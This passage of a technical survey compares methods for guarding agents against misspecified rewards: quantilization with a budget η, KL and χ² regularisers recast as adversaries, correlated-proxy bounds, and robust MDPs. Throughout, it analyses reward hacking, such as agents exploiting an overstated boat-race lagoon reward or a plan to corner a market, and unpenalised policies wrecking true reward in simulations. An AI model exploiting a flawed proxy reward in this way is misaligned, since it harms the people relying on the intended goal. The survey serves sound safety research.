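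Rare, large errors are the main difficulty. Suppose the stated reward is too high by 100 in a state where σ spends 0.1 per cent of its time, and correct everywhere else. Then η is 0.1, but a sample of 500 states has a 61 per cent chance of missing the bad state. If all 500 are correct, the designer can be 95 per cent confident only that σ spends less than about 0.6 per cent of its time in bad states, so if errors can be as large as 100, η could still be as high as 0.6. In the three-action example, a cautious designer would then have the agent match σ, and would need about 1,500 states without an error to lower the bound on η to 0.2. Showing that η is small therefore takes a lot of evidence, or a good argument that large errors are impossible.

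Noise in the judgements pushes the estimate the other way. If the stated reward is exactly right but each judgement is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated average overstatement is about 0.4 instead of 0. This bias at least errs on the side of caution, and averaging several judgements of the same state reduces it.

It is tempting to average the errors with their signs, but overstatements and understatements then cancel. A reward that is 1 too high half the time and 1 too low the other half has an average error of 0 and an η of 0.5. Carey proves a result for single choices that covers a designer who knows only the net average error, k, and that no action is better than its stated utility by more than c. A q-quantilizer then guarantees its stated utility minus k/q, minus a further (1/q − 1)c. The same bound holds in an MDP with t in place of 1/q. To see why,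 add c to every stated reward, so that none is too low. The average overstatement is now k + c, and the guaranteed value is

stated reward + c − (k + c)t.

The designer should therefore use k + c as the budget. If k is 0.1 and c is 0.2, the agent in the example should play actions b and c equally often, whereas with a budget of k alone it would always play action c.

η also depends on the zero point of the reward. Suppose an audit finds that the stated reward is 0.5 too high in every state. Then η is 0.5 and the agent matches σ, even though a uniform error overstates every policy's value by the same amount and gives no reason for caution. If the designer first subtracts 0.5 from all the rewards, the remaining error is 0 and the agent can safely play c. More generally, correcting known errors in R is better than leaving them for η to cover, because the adversary can concentrate the budget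 wherever it does the most damage.

η has the same units as the reward. If the rewards in the example are converted from dollars to cents, the thresholds become 20 and 40, and an η of 0.3 has to become 30. If η stayed at 0.3, the agent would always play c. A cap on t has no units, so it needs no conversion. Laidlaw and colleagues make the strength of their penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the stated reward under the reference policy, so it adjusts automatically when the units change.

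### When η is wrong

Suppose that the designer sets η but the true budget is η′. The agent's policy, and so its maximum ratio t, stays the same, and its guaranteed value becomes

QV(η) − t(η′ − η).

If η is set below the adversary's true budget, the guarantee falls by t for each unit of the shortfall. Low settings of η produce the largest t, so they lose the most from a given error. With η set to 0.1, the agent always plays c, and the designer expects it to secure at least 2.5. If the true budget is 0.3, that policy guarantees only 0.5, a fall of 10 × 0.2 = 2. With η set to 0.5, the same error lowers the guarantee from 0.4 to 0.2.

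| Policy | Chosen when η is | Guarantee if η′ = 0.1 | If η′ = 0.3 | If η′ = 0.5 | If η′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | Below 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −6.5 |
| b and c equally | 0.2 to 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Cap of 3 | (tie at 0.4) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| Match σ | Above 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

This fragility can be much worse when σ rarely visits the states that look best. If σ played c only once in 10,000 times, always playing c would have a maximum ratio of 10,000. An underestimate of 0.001 would then lower the guarantee by 10, almost three times the policy's stated reward.

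For proportional errors in η, the loss depends on ηt rather than t. If the true budget is twice the setting, the guarantee falls by ηt, which is 1 at η = 0.1 and 1.5 at η = 0.3, so a low setting is not especially sensitive to an error of a factor of two. A low estimate is risky because it can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, for instance when a sample misses a rare state.

If η is set too high, the guarantee still holds, but the policy misses opportunities. In the example, this lowers the guaranteed value by at most 2.6, the difference between the stated rewards of always playing c and of matching σ. If η is set too low, the loss has no such limit, because the true budget could be arbitrarily large.

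The method of Everitt and colleagues has a similar asymmetry. Their quantilizing agent picks at random among states whose observed reward is above a cut-off, which depends on the assumed share of states with a wrong reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an assumed share of 0.1 per cent, the cut-off is about 0.97, and the agent's average regret is at most 0.06 if the assumption is correct. If the true share is 1 per cent, the bound rises to 0.34, compared with 0.19 for the right cut-off. If the assumed share is 1 per cent but the true share is 0.1 per cent, the bound is 0.11 instead of 0.06. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent could adapt the cut-off by itself.

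A designer can't tell from the stated reward that η is set badly. As η falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the stated reward in the example rises from 0.9 to 3.5, whatever the true budget is. Demski and Garrabrant object to quantilization for this reason: the designer can keep adjusting a parameter that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. QV can't reveal a bad setting either, because its calculation assumes that η is right. Liu and colleagues face the same problem with a different parameter, the correlation between the stated and true rewards. They acknowledge that when this correlation is unknown, it is unclear which worst case is meaningful.

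A designer who is unsure of the true budget can maximise the average guaranteed value by setting η to the mean of the possible budgets. This works because a policy's guaranteed value is linear in the true budget, so its average depends only on the mean. Suppose the true budget is 0.05 with probability 95 per cent and 5 with probability 5 per cent. The mean is about 0.3, so the agent should play b and c equally, although it would always play c if η were set to the most likely budget. If the true budget turns out to be 5, even playing b and c equally guarantees only −22.5, compared with −4.1 for matching σ. A designer who can't accept such a result has to set η to the largest plausible budget instead.

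## Adversarial rewards and regularised policies

Kosoy starts from an adversary and derives a penalty on the maximum ratio. Designers of practical methods usually start from a penalty, called a regulariser. They subtract it from the reward to keep a policy close to a reference policy or to keep its behaviour varied, and get some protection against errors in the reward as a by-product. For a large class of regularisers, we can work out which adversary each one guards against, and so compare methods by the reward errors they protect against.

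### Turning a penalty into an adversary

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a general result about objectives that are concave functions of the occupancy. A function is concave if a mixture of two occupancies scores at least as well as the same mixture of their scores. Expected reward minus a convex penalty has this form. Write Ω(Z) for the penalty, L(s) for the amount that an adversary takes off the reward of state s, and Best(R − L) for the value of an ordinary optimal policy when the reward is R − L. Then

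max_Z [Σ_s Z(s)R(s) − Ω(Z)] = inf_L [Best(R − L) + Ω*(L)].

The left side is the penalised problem, in which Z ranges over attainable occupancies. On the right, an adversary changes the reward to make the best achievable value as low as possible, but has to pay a charge Ω*(L) for the change:

Ω*(L) = sup_Z [Σ_s Z(s)L(s) − Ω(Z)].

Here Z ranges over all lists of non-negative numbers, whether or not they sum to 1.

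The proof has two main steps. First, a convex penalty equals the largest value of Σ_s Z(s)L(s) − Ω*(L) over all L, so the penalised problem is a game in which the agent picks Z and the adversary replies with L. Second, a minimax theorem lets the adversary move first, which leaves the agent with an ordinary MDP whose reward is R − L.

Kosoy's objective is one case, with Ω(Z) equal to η times the largest value of Z(s)/Z_σ(s). This is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. To find the charge, fix the maximum ratio at t. The sum of Z(s)L(s) is then largest when Z(s) is tZ_σ(s) wherever L is positive and 0 elsewhere, so the charge is the largest value over t of

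t × [Σ_s Z_σ(s) max(L(s), 0) − η].

If the average reduction under σ is at most η, the bracket is not positive, so the best t is 0 and the charge is 0. If the average is above η, the expression grows without limit as t does, so the charge is infinite. The adversary can therefore make any change within its budget without a charge, but none beyond it. This is Kosoy's game, except that this adversary may also raise rewards, which never helps it.

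Husain and colleagues also prove that the best policy for the penalised problem is an ordinary optimal policy for the worst-case reward, if both exist. In the three-action example with η = 0.3, the worst penalties make b and c equally good and a worse, so playing b and c with equal probability is optimal for the worst-case reward. A designer can read this reward as an explanation of the agent's caution.

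The theorem does not establish whether real errors resemble the worst case. In a small test, Husain and colleagues trained agents on rewards that were too high in bad situations. For a simulated pendulum, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or lower, and for a simulated running robot, about 3 to every reward of 0 or lower. Some agents also received a bonus for varied actions. When scored on the true reward, agents with a moderate bonus did better than agents with none, but a large bonus worsened performance. The bonus involves no trusted policy, so these results support penalties in general more than they support Kosoy's.

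### The adversary behind a KL penalty

The most common penalty is the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities and those of a reference policy. Companies use it when they train language models on human ratings, to keep the model's answers close to those it gave before. Brekelmans and colleagues derive the adversary behind it. The agent maximises expected reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence, averaged over the states it visits. Let Δ(s,a) be the amount that the adversary takes off the reward for action a in state s. The adversary's limit is that in every state

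Σ_a σ(a|s) exp(βΔ(s,a)) ≤ 1,

and its worst choice against a policy π is

Δ(s,a) = (1/β) ln[π(a|s)/σ(a|s)].

This choice reaches the limit exactly, because the exponential turns each term into π(a|s), and these terms sum to 1. Its average under π is the KL divergence divided by β, which is the penalty.

The parameter β works in the opposite direction from η. The penalty's strength is 1/β, so a small β means a strong adversary. As β approaches 0, the limit on the adversary becomes the rule that the average of Δ under σ can't be positive, and the agent copies σ. As β grows, the adversary loses the ability to lower any reward, and the agent approaches an ordinary optimal policy.

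The same rule about the average holds for every β, since the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The adversary can lower some rewards only if it raises others, and it can never reduce σ's expected reward. Kosoy's adversary can reduce σ's expected reward by up to η without raising any rewards.

In the trading example from the second section, the KL agent with β = 0.5 corners the market 73 per cent of the time, speculates 11 per cent, rebalances 8 per cent and holds 8 per cent.

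| Plan | Stated utility | After the KL adversary (β = 0.5) | After Kosoy's adversary (η = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner the market | 10 | 4.64 | 3 |
| Speculate | 4 | 4.64 | 3 |
| Rebalance | 2 | 4.64 | 2 |
| Hold | 1 | 4.64 | 1 |

The KL adversary lowers the reward of the best plan and raises the rewards of the other three until all four are equal. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world, where the agent earns 5 for collecting a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

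Each policy does badly against the other's adversary. With η = 0.5, Kosoy's adversary holds this KL agent to about 0.68. Even with the best β, a KL policy guarantees only about 1.71, compared with 1.7 for copying the traders and 3 for the 0.2-quantilizer. At every β, the KL agent raises the probability of cornering the market by the largest factor, and the adversary uses its whole budget there. But against the KL adversary with β = 0.5, the 0.2-quantilizer guarantees only 2.28, about half the KL agent's guarantee. Which policy is safer depends on which adversary's limit describes the real errors.

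The reference policy matters even when it is uniform. Rewarding high entropy, a measure of how varied the actions are, leads to the same policy as a KL penalty towards uniformly random actions. But the two objectives differ by a constant, and Brekelmans and colleagues show that this changes the guarantee. With the entropy reward, the worst-case adversary only raises rewards, which had led earlier researchers to suggest that stronger regularisation might make a policy less robust. With the KL penalty, stronger regularisation makes the policy more robust.

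### What KL misses in rare states

A KL penalty can also compare occupancies instead of action probabilities. The adversary then faces a single constraint on an average over states, Σ_s Z_σ(s) exp(βL(s)) ≤ 1. This removes the weakness of penalties on individual decisions, but the penalty is still weak in states that σ rarely visits.

Take a rarer version of the state that earlier showed how far KL and the maximum ratio can differ. Now σ spends a millionth of its time there and π a thousandth, so the KL divergence is

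0.001 × ln 1,000 + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006

nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Now suppose that the stated reward of this state is 10,000 too high. The reference policy loses 0.01 on average and π loses 10. A quantilal agent with η = 0.01 subtracts 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 from π's stated value, which is exactly the loss. A KL penalty with β = 1 subtracts 0.006.

A strong enough KL penalty would cover the loss too. Allowing for errors that cost σ something on average, the limit on π's loss for any β is

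(1/β) [KL + ln Σ_s Z_σ(s) exp(βL(s))].

In this example the expression reaches its minimum of 10 when 1/β is about 1,450. Finding that setting requires knowing roughly how large the rare error might be, whereas choosing η requires only the error's average. The strong penalty also discourages harmless changes. If π increased the share of time spent in some other state from a tenth to a fifth, the KL penalty would be about 64, while the quantilal agent's penalty would be 0.02.

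The reason is the exponential in the adversary's limit. Under a KL limit, the largest possible error in a state grows only logarithmically as the state becomes rarer. Under Kosoy's limit, it is inversely proportional to how often σ visits the state, so a state visited a tenth as often can have an error ten times as large. If no error can be very large, for instance because the true reward has a known range, Kosoy's rule may be needlessly cautious about rare states.

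### One budget for all states

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, start from the adversary, as Kosoy does. The transitions are known, and the true reward may differ from the stated one anywhere, as long as the total difference stays within a budget α. They measure the total with a p-norm, which raises the size of each difference to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the sum of the sizes, and as p grows the largest difference dominates.

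For any compact, convex set of possible rewards, they prove that some stationary policy has the best guarantee and that the agent loses nothing by moving first. For the p-norm budget, the guaranteed value is

Σ_s Z_π(s)R(s) − α‖Z_π‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The adversary reaches this worst case by lowering rewards most where the agent spends the most time. Gadot and colleagues work with state-action pairs, but the formula is the same for states. When p = 1, q is infinite and the norm is the largest share of time the agent spends in any one state.

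This penalty contains no reference policy, and it rewards the agent for spreading its time evenly rather than for behaving normally. In the two-state boat race, an agent with p = 1 and α above 0.5 would spend half its time in the lagoon, compared with a fifth for the human pilot. Its true value would be 0.25, below the pilot's 0.4.

Gadot and colleagues extend the result to weighted norms, and weighting each state by Z_σ(s) brings the reference policy back in. The penalty becomes

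α [Σ_s Z_σ(s) (Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s))^q]^(1/q).

With p = 1 this is α times the maximum ratio. Kosoy's penalty set is therefore the one-sided version of their weighted p = 1 case, with α = η. The average size of the error under σ is at most η, and the adversary may only lower rewards. This restriction doesn't affect the worst case, which never involves raising a reward. As in Kosoy's game, the adversary can change the reward by any amount in a state with zero weight.

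With p = 2, the penalty depends on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) under π, minus 1. The table shows three versions of the penalty for the rare state above, where π actually loses 10.

| p | What the budget limits, under σ | Budget needed | Factor for π | Bound on π's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average size of the error | 0.01 | Maximum ratio = 1,000 | 10 |
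| 2 | Root-mean-square error | 10 | √(1 + χ²) ≈ 1.41 | 14.1 |
| ∞ | Largest error in any state | 10,000 | 1 for every policy | 10,000 |

All three bounds are correct, but the p = ∞ bound gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another. The p = 1 bound is the tightest here because the whole error is in the state with the largest ratio. If the error were spread evenly over all states, the p = 1 bound would be 1,000 times too high and the p = ∞ bound would be exact.

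### Why the usual recursion is too cautious

Robust Bellman recursion assumes an adversary that acts independently in each state. Gadot and colleagues prove that when the adversary's budget is shared across states, the recursion instead solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the set of possible rewards. In a rectangular set, the adversary's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in other states.

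In Kosoy's game, this would let the adversary spend the whole budget in every state at once. The worst-case loss would then be η times the sum of the ratios, instead of η times the largest ratio. The table applies this to the three-action example with η = 0.3. Action c leads to B or C with equal probability, so the ratios for always playing c are 3.33 for B, 10 for C and 1 for the start state, which add up to 14.33.

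| Policy | Largest ratio | Sum of ratios | Guarantee, shared budget | Guarantee, separate budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.125 | −0.175 |
| Always c | 10 | 14.33 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| b and c equally | 5 | 11 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Reference policy σ | 1 | 4 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

The recursion would choose a, although a guarantees only 0.125 in the real game and playing b and c equally guarantees 1.0. It would even rank a above copying σ. The adversary in the recursion could reduce σ's reward by 1.2 on average, four times the assumed budget, and the excess grows with the number of states.

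Gadot and colleagues use a gradient method instead of the recursion. It computes the worst reward for the current policy, moves the policy a small step in the direction that does better against that reward, and repeats. They prove that after k steps the gap to the best guarantee is at most proportional to 1/k. The proof requires p to be strictly between 1 and infinity, so it does not cover Kosoy's case.

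At p = 1 the guaranteed value has kinks where the state with the largest ratio changes, and quantilal policies are often exactly at a kink. In the three-action example, the policy that plays b and c equally is at a kink, and a method that takes fixed-size steps can keep overshooting it. Kosoy's linear program avoids this problem, but it needs a list of all the states.

A designer with too many states to list might try a value of p just above 1. But in the rare state, the factor would be only about 285 at p = 1.1 and about 872 at p = 1.01, rather than 1,000. A designer who kept the same budget would underestimate the possible loss.

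### Correlated proxies and the χ² penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues arrive at a χ² penalty from their assumption that the stated and true rewards have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. Let x be the amount by which π improves on σ in stated reward, measured in standard deviations of the stated reward under σ. They prove that the improvement in true reward, measured in its own standard deviations, is at least

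(1/r) [x − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

provided that π never visits a state-action pair that σ never visits. The χ² divergence compares the occupancies of these pairs. If the bound is positive, π is better than σ on the true reward. Nothing guarantees that such a policy exists, but a designer who knows r can check whether a particular policy qualifies.

Liu and colleagues take the same assumption and solve for the exact worst case, which gives the bound

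rx − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − x²).

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and x = 0.9, the first bound is about 0.38 and the second about 0.46. Both bounds are positive exactly when x is above √((1 − r²)χ²), which is 0.6 in this case, so they guarantee an improvement on σ for the same policies. They can still rank those policies differently.

The χ² divergence penalises rare states more heavily than KL does, but less heavily than the maximum ratio does. Each visit adds to KL in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio, and to χ² in proportion to the ratio. Capping the maximum ratio at t caps χ² at t − 1, but a cap on χ² does not cap the ratio. If σ spends 10^−10 of its time in a state and π spends 10^−6 there, χ² is 0.01, but the ratio is 10,000. An error that causes an average loss of 0.001 under σ could then cause an average loss of 10 under π.

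Neither assumption implies the other. In the two-state boat race, entering the lagoon raises the stated reward and lowers the true one, so their correlation under the human pilot is −1 and the χ² bound doesn't apply. Kosoy's guarantee still holds, with η = 0.2. A uniform overstatement, however, leaves the correlation perfect and so doesn't affect the χ² method, but η has to be large enough to include it.

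Liu and colleagues also address the worry that the worst case may be absurd. If the designer knows that the true reward is a weighted sum of certain features, such as speed and the distance between cars, the adversary can choose only the weights, whereas Kosoy's adversary is not restricted in this way. The restriction makes the agent less cautious, and the designer can see from the worst weights which features the agent could exploit.

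### Tests of penalised policies

Gadot and colleagues compared adversaries with shared and separate budgets on small random problems with 5 to 15 states. They trained one policy against each, drew 1,000 random rewards around the stated reward, and averaged each policy's worst 5 per cent of results. The shared-budget policy did better on this average and was less sensitive to a wrong choice of α. Since the rewards were random, the test measures performance under bad luck rather than under a targeted adversary.

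They then tested larger problems with 10 random seeds each. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley; in Ant, a four-legged robot has to walk forwards. Both rewards included an extra penalty within a certain range of accelerations or positions, and they changed that range after training. When the new range was far from the original, the agents with an occupancy penalty did better than both agents from a standard learning algorithm and agents that had trained on many versions of the reward. None of these agents had a reference policy, so the results support a shared budget but don't test closeness to σ.

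Laidlaw and colleagues did use reference policies, in five environments where optimising the stated reward does serious damage. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds. For each occupancy penalty, it reports the better of two versions, one based on states and the other on state-action pairs. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
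|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin treatment | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did far worse than the reference policy. Penalising occupancy instead of actions made the largest difference in the insulin and pandemic simulations, where KL on actions gave almost no improvement or none at all. For the language model, penalising actions is the same as penalising occupancy, since each answer counts as a single choice. When applied to occupancy, χ² usually had only a small advantage over KL, and KL did better in the pandemic simulation. A policy trained on the true reward in that simulation reached −2.65, so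 the policies trained with either penalty missed most of the possible gain.

These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which the experimenters picked by looking at the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can do this when the true reward is unknown. They instead chose the strength by the worst-case result, and trained policies against their exact worst case in the same five environments. These policies had better worst-case results than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and similar true rewards. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. Over most of the range of correlations, their policies had a higher average reward and less variation.

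Some policies visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, where the worst case is unlimited. Liu and colleagues excluded these runs, an important group of failures, from the worst-case scores and reported the time spent in such pairs separately.

The cause was poor estimates of the occupancy ratio. Because there are too many states to list, both methods train a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and calculate the ratio from its output. Laidlaw and colleagues' version updated this network too few times, so the agent didn't receive the large penalties it should have in unfamiliar states. Training the network more greatly reduced the time the agent spent in those states. But in the pandemic and insulin simulations, the network's estimated ratios were small for every policy, and Liu and colleagues could not rule out that it had missed rare events.

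Their bound on the average error of the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many samples. The average is taken under σ, so it can hide large errors in states that σ rarely visits. An average error of 0.001 is compatible with an error of 1,000 in a state where σ spends a millionth of its time. A χ² penalty is vulnerable to such errors, and a penalty on the maximum ratio is more vulnerable, because a single badly estimated state can determine the whole penalty.

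## Adversarial transitions in robust Markov decision processes

Kosoy's adversary changes the reward and leaves the transition probabilities T alone. A robust MDP usually keeps the reward fixed and lets an adversary choose the transitions, because engineers often estimate T from a limited record of past transitions. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) warn that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in that estimate. They and Iyengar independently published the standard theory in 2005. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended it to a wider class of errors in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013).

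The designer starts from a nominal model T, usually the best estimate, and surrounds it with an uncertainty set U of transition functions that the evidence does not rule out. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max_π min_{T′∈U} (value of π when the transitions are T′ and the reward is R).

A common choice for U is a divergence ball. For each state and action, it contains every distribution over next states whose distance from the nominal one is at most some radius. The distance may be the KL divergence or the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

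Unlike η, the radius can be set from observed transitions, without anyone judging how good the outcomes really are. About 100 trials of an action with two possible outcomes are enough to estimate their probabilities to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. If U contains the true transitions with probability 95 per cent, the worst-case value is a valid lower bound with at least that probability. Proving this is an exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026).

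### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

Most of the theory assumes rectangular uncertainty, which comes in two forms. Under state-action rectangularity, the adversary picks a distribution from a set U(s,a) for each state and action, and no pick limits any other. The best guaranteed value V(s) from each state then satisfies a robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1−λ)R(s) + λ max_a min_{p∈U(s,a)} Σ_s′ p(s′)V(s′).

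This is the ordinary equation for the best value with one extra step, in which the adversary picks the worst distribution in U(s,a). It can be solved by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, since each round multiplies the largest error by at most λ. The policy that takes the maximising action in each state is deterministic and stationary, and it is optimal from every starting state, which a quantilal policy need not be.

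Under state rectangularity, the adversary still treats each state separately but may face a joint limit on the actions within it. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study sets in which the distances for all the actions in a state share one budget. The agent now chooses a distribution over actions, and the equation becomes

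V(s) = (1−λ)R(s) + λ max_π(·|s) min_{p∈U(s)} Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ p(s′|a)V(s′).

Sharing a budget makes the adversary weaker and the agent less cautious, but the best policy may have to randomise.

The recursion works because, once the agent's stationary policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is also an MDP. Grand-Clément treats the adversary as the decision-maker in an ordinary MDP whose actions in state s are the distributions in U(s). An ordinary MDP has a best policy that makes one fixed choice per state, and under rectangularity any combination of these choices belongs to U.

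State rectangularity also needs U to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Grand-Clément shows why with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the agent then returns to the start. U contains just two models, which differ in which action leads to the good state. With λ = 0.8, the best stationary policy tosses a coin at every choice and guarantees 0.22. An agent with a memory can toss the coin once, see where it ends up, and choose correctly from then on, which guarantees 0.36. If U also contains the models in between, the adversary can make both actions lead to the good state half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn, and 0.22 is the most it can guarantee.

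*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) examines 36 combinations of what the agent and the adversary may remember, whether the agent may randomise, and whether U is convex. The robust Bellman equation fails in the cases where the agent can learn something useful about the adversary by experimenting. Kosoy's game avoids this problem without any such condition because the agent never observes the penalties, whereas it does observe the states that transitions lead to.

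### Different errors, different policies

In the three-action example, the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 3 and 11. Suppose the adversary can move probability mass δ among these states after the first action, with a separate allowance for each action. It moves mass from the best state the action can reach to A, the worst. For action c, it moves mass from C, which lowers the expected reward before discounting from 7 to 7 − 10δ. For b, the expected reward falls from 3 to 3 − 2δ. Action a already leads to A, so its expected reward stays at 1.

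Action c therefore beats b whenever 8δ is less than 4, or δ is below 0.5. At δ = 0.5 the adversary has emptied C, and from there on the two actions tie. Action b is never better than c, yet the quantilal policy at η = 0.3 plays b half the time.

The table compares the two guarantees. Discounting halves the transition scores, because every policy spends half its time in the start state.

| Policy | Guarantee against transition errors, δ = 0.1 | Guarantee against reward errors, η = 0.3 |
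|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Always b | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Always c | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| b and c equally | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Reference policy σ | 0.84 | 0.6 |

The transition adversary can make C harder to reach, but a run that gets there still earns 11. Since c leads either to B or to somewhere better, an agent that believes the stated rewards has no reason to prefer b. Kosoy's adversary doesn't block the route to C but can cut the reward there to −1, so the quantilal policy sometimes plays b.

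So the choice between the methods depends on what the designer doubts. The robust MDP is the right method if the designer doubts that c reaches C half the time. It would not help in the boat race, where an agent with perfect knowledge of the transitions would still go straight for the lagoon.

Both robust and quantilal policies can randomise. If the adversary has a single allowance δ shared across all three actions, the uncertainty set is state-rectangular. For δ below 0.4, the robust agent still always plays c. For δ between 0.4 and 0.5, it does better by playing c with probability 1/6 and b with probability 5/6, because the adversary then gains equally from attacking either action. At δ = 0.45, this mix scores 2.92 before discounting, compared with 2.5 for always playing c and 2.1 for always playing b. The quantilal policy at η = 0.3 plays b and c with equal probability.

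### Sets that link different states

Rectangular sets can be far too pessimistic about transitions, as they are about rewards, because they let the adversary make the largest allowed error everywhere at once. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this geometrically. If one budget limits the total error, the possible models form a ball, and the smallest rectangular set around it is like a box. A circle fills 79 per cent of the square around it, but a ball in ten dimensions fills only 0.25 per cent of its box. The rest of the box consists of models the designer never meant to include.

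When the states are linked, however, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard for general convex sets. According to *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wiesemann and colleagues' original proof starts from the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities. Grand-Clément gives a proof that is easier to picture, adapted from work by Goh and coauthors.

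A map has N towns, some joined by one-way roads. A traveller starts at home, earns 1 for each step spent there, and makes no choices. The adversary sets the probability of each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must sum to 1, and so must those of the roads into it. The condition on incoming roads links the towns, because raising the probability of one road into a town leaves less for the others.

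The adversary wants to keep the traveller away from home. Under the two conditions, the average time between visits home can't exceed N steps. Variation around that average helps the traveller, because an early return adds more discounted value than an equally late one removes. The traveller's value is therefore at least

(1−λ)/(1−λ^N),

and the adversary can hold it to this level only if every return takes exactly N steps. That requires a tour through all the towns. Anyone who could compute the worst case quickly could therefore tell quickly whether a map has such a tour, the same hard problem that arose for deterministic policies in constrained MDPs. With four towns and λ = 0.8, a tour gives the traveller 0.339. Moving to a random town at each step, which also takes four steps on average to return, gives 0.4.

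This difficulty does not arise with reward errors, because when T is fixed, a policy's occupancy is fixed and its value is linear in the reward. That linearity is why Gadot and colleagues could allow a budget shared across states. Changing one transition probability, however, alters the time spent in every state downstream, and the value is no longer a convex function of the adversary's choice.

Some robust problems are still tractable when the adversary's choices in different states are linked. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, build every transition distribution as a fixed mixture of a few uncertain factors, each of which the adversary chooses separately. In their simplest case, two states share one unknown distribution w. The smallest rectangular set containing this model would let the two states have different distributions. But Grand-Clément, Si and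 Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this larger set gives the same worst case if rewards don't depend on the next state, because the adversary's best choice in both states is the w with the lowest average value.

This also means that such factor models are no less pessimistic than the rectangular sets around them. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, without an assumption on the rewards, rectangular sets are the only ones for which a Bellman-style recursion always evaluates policies correctly.

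The remaining methods don't use the recursion. Kumar and colleagues point out that the original hardness proof needs a set with many separate linear constraints, whereas a ball has only one limit on the total error. This removes one argument that the problem is hard for balls, but doesn't prove that it is easy. Their method splits the ball into infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget among states and actions, and searches for the worst division. In their experiments, it evaluates a policy much faster than brute force.

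### How hard the rectangular cases are

Rectangular problems are fast to solve approximately because the recursion converges at a known rate. Exact solutions are harder to compute than for an ordinary MDP or a quantilal policy. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) consider sets of transition probabilities described by linear inequalities. Under state-action rectangularity, a single linear program evaluates a deterministic policy, and a method that alternates between evaluating and improving the policy takes polynomial time if λ is fixed.

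If λ is part of the input, a polynomial-time method would also solve parity games, a family of infinite games on graphs, in polynomial time. Whether that is possible was a long-standing open question when Suilen and Pérez wrote. For state rectangularity, they showed only that the memory required grows polynomially. They also noted that their method would be strongly polynomial for a fixed λ if the linear programs could be solved in strongly polynomial time, which OpenAI's algorithm of November 2026 makes possible.

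Under state rectangularity, an optimal stationary policy may have to use irrational probabilities. Grand-Clément describes a problem with two states, two actions and whole-number rewards in which every optimal stationary policy does so, with one action having probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Kosoy's game avoids this complication because its linear program never needs irrational probabilities when its inputs are rational.

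In practice, good approximations are enough, and they now take much less computation. Ho and colleagues reduce each step of the recursion to a few simple projection problems. Their method runs several orders of magnitude faster than commercial software, and often takes only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary MDP. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) show in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* that a fast algorithm from 1991 can run forever on a game with three states, even though it came with a proof of convergence. Their replacement always converges and was several orders of magnitude faster than the other convergent methods they tested.

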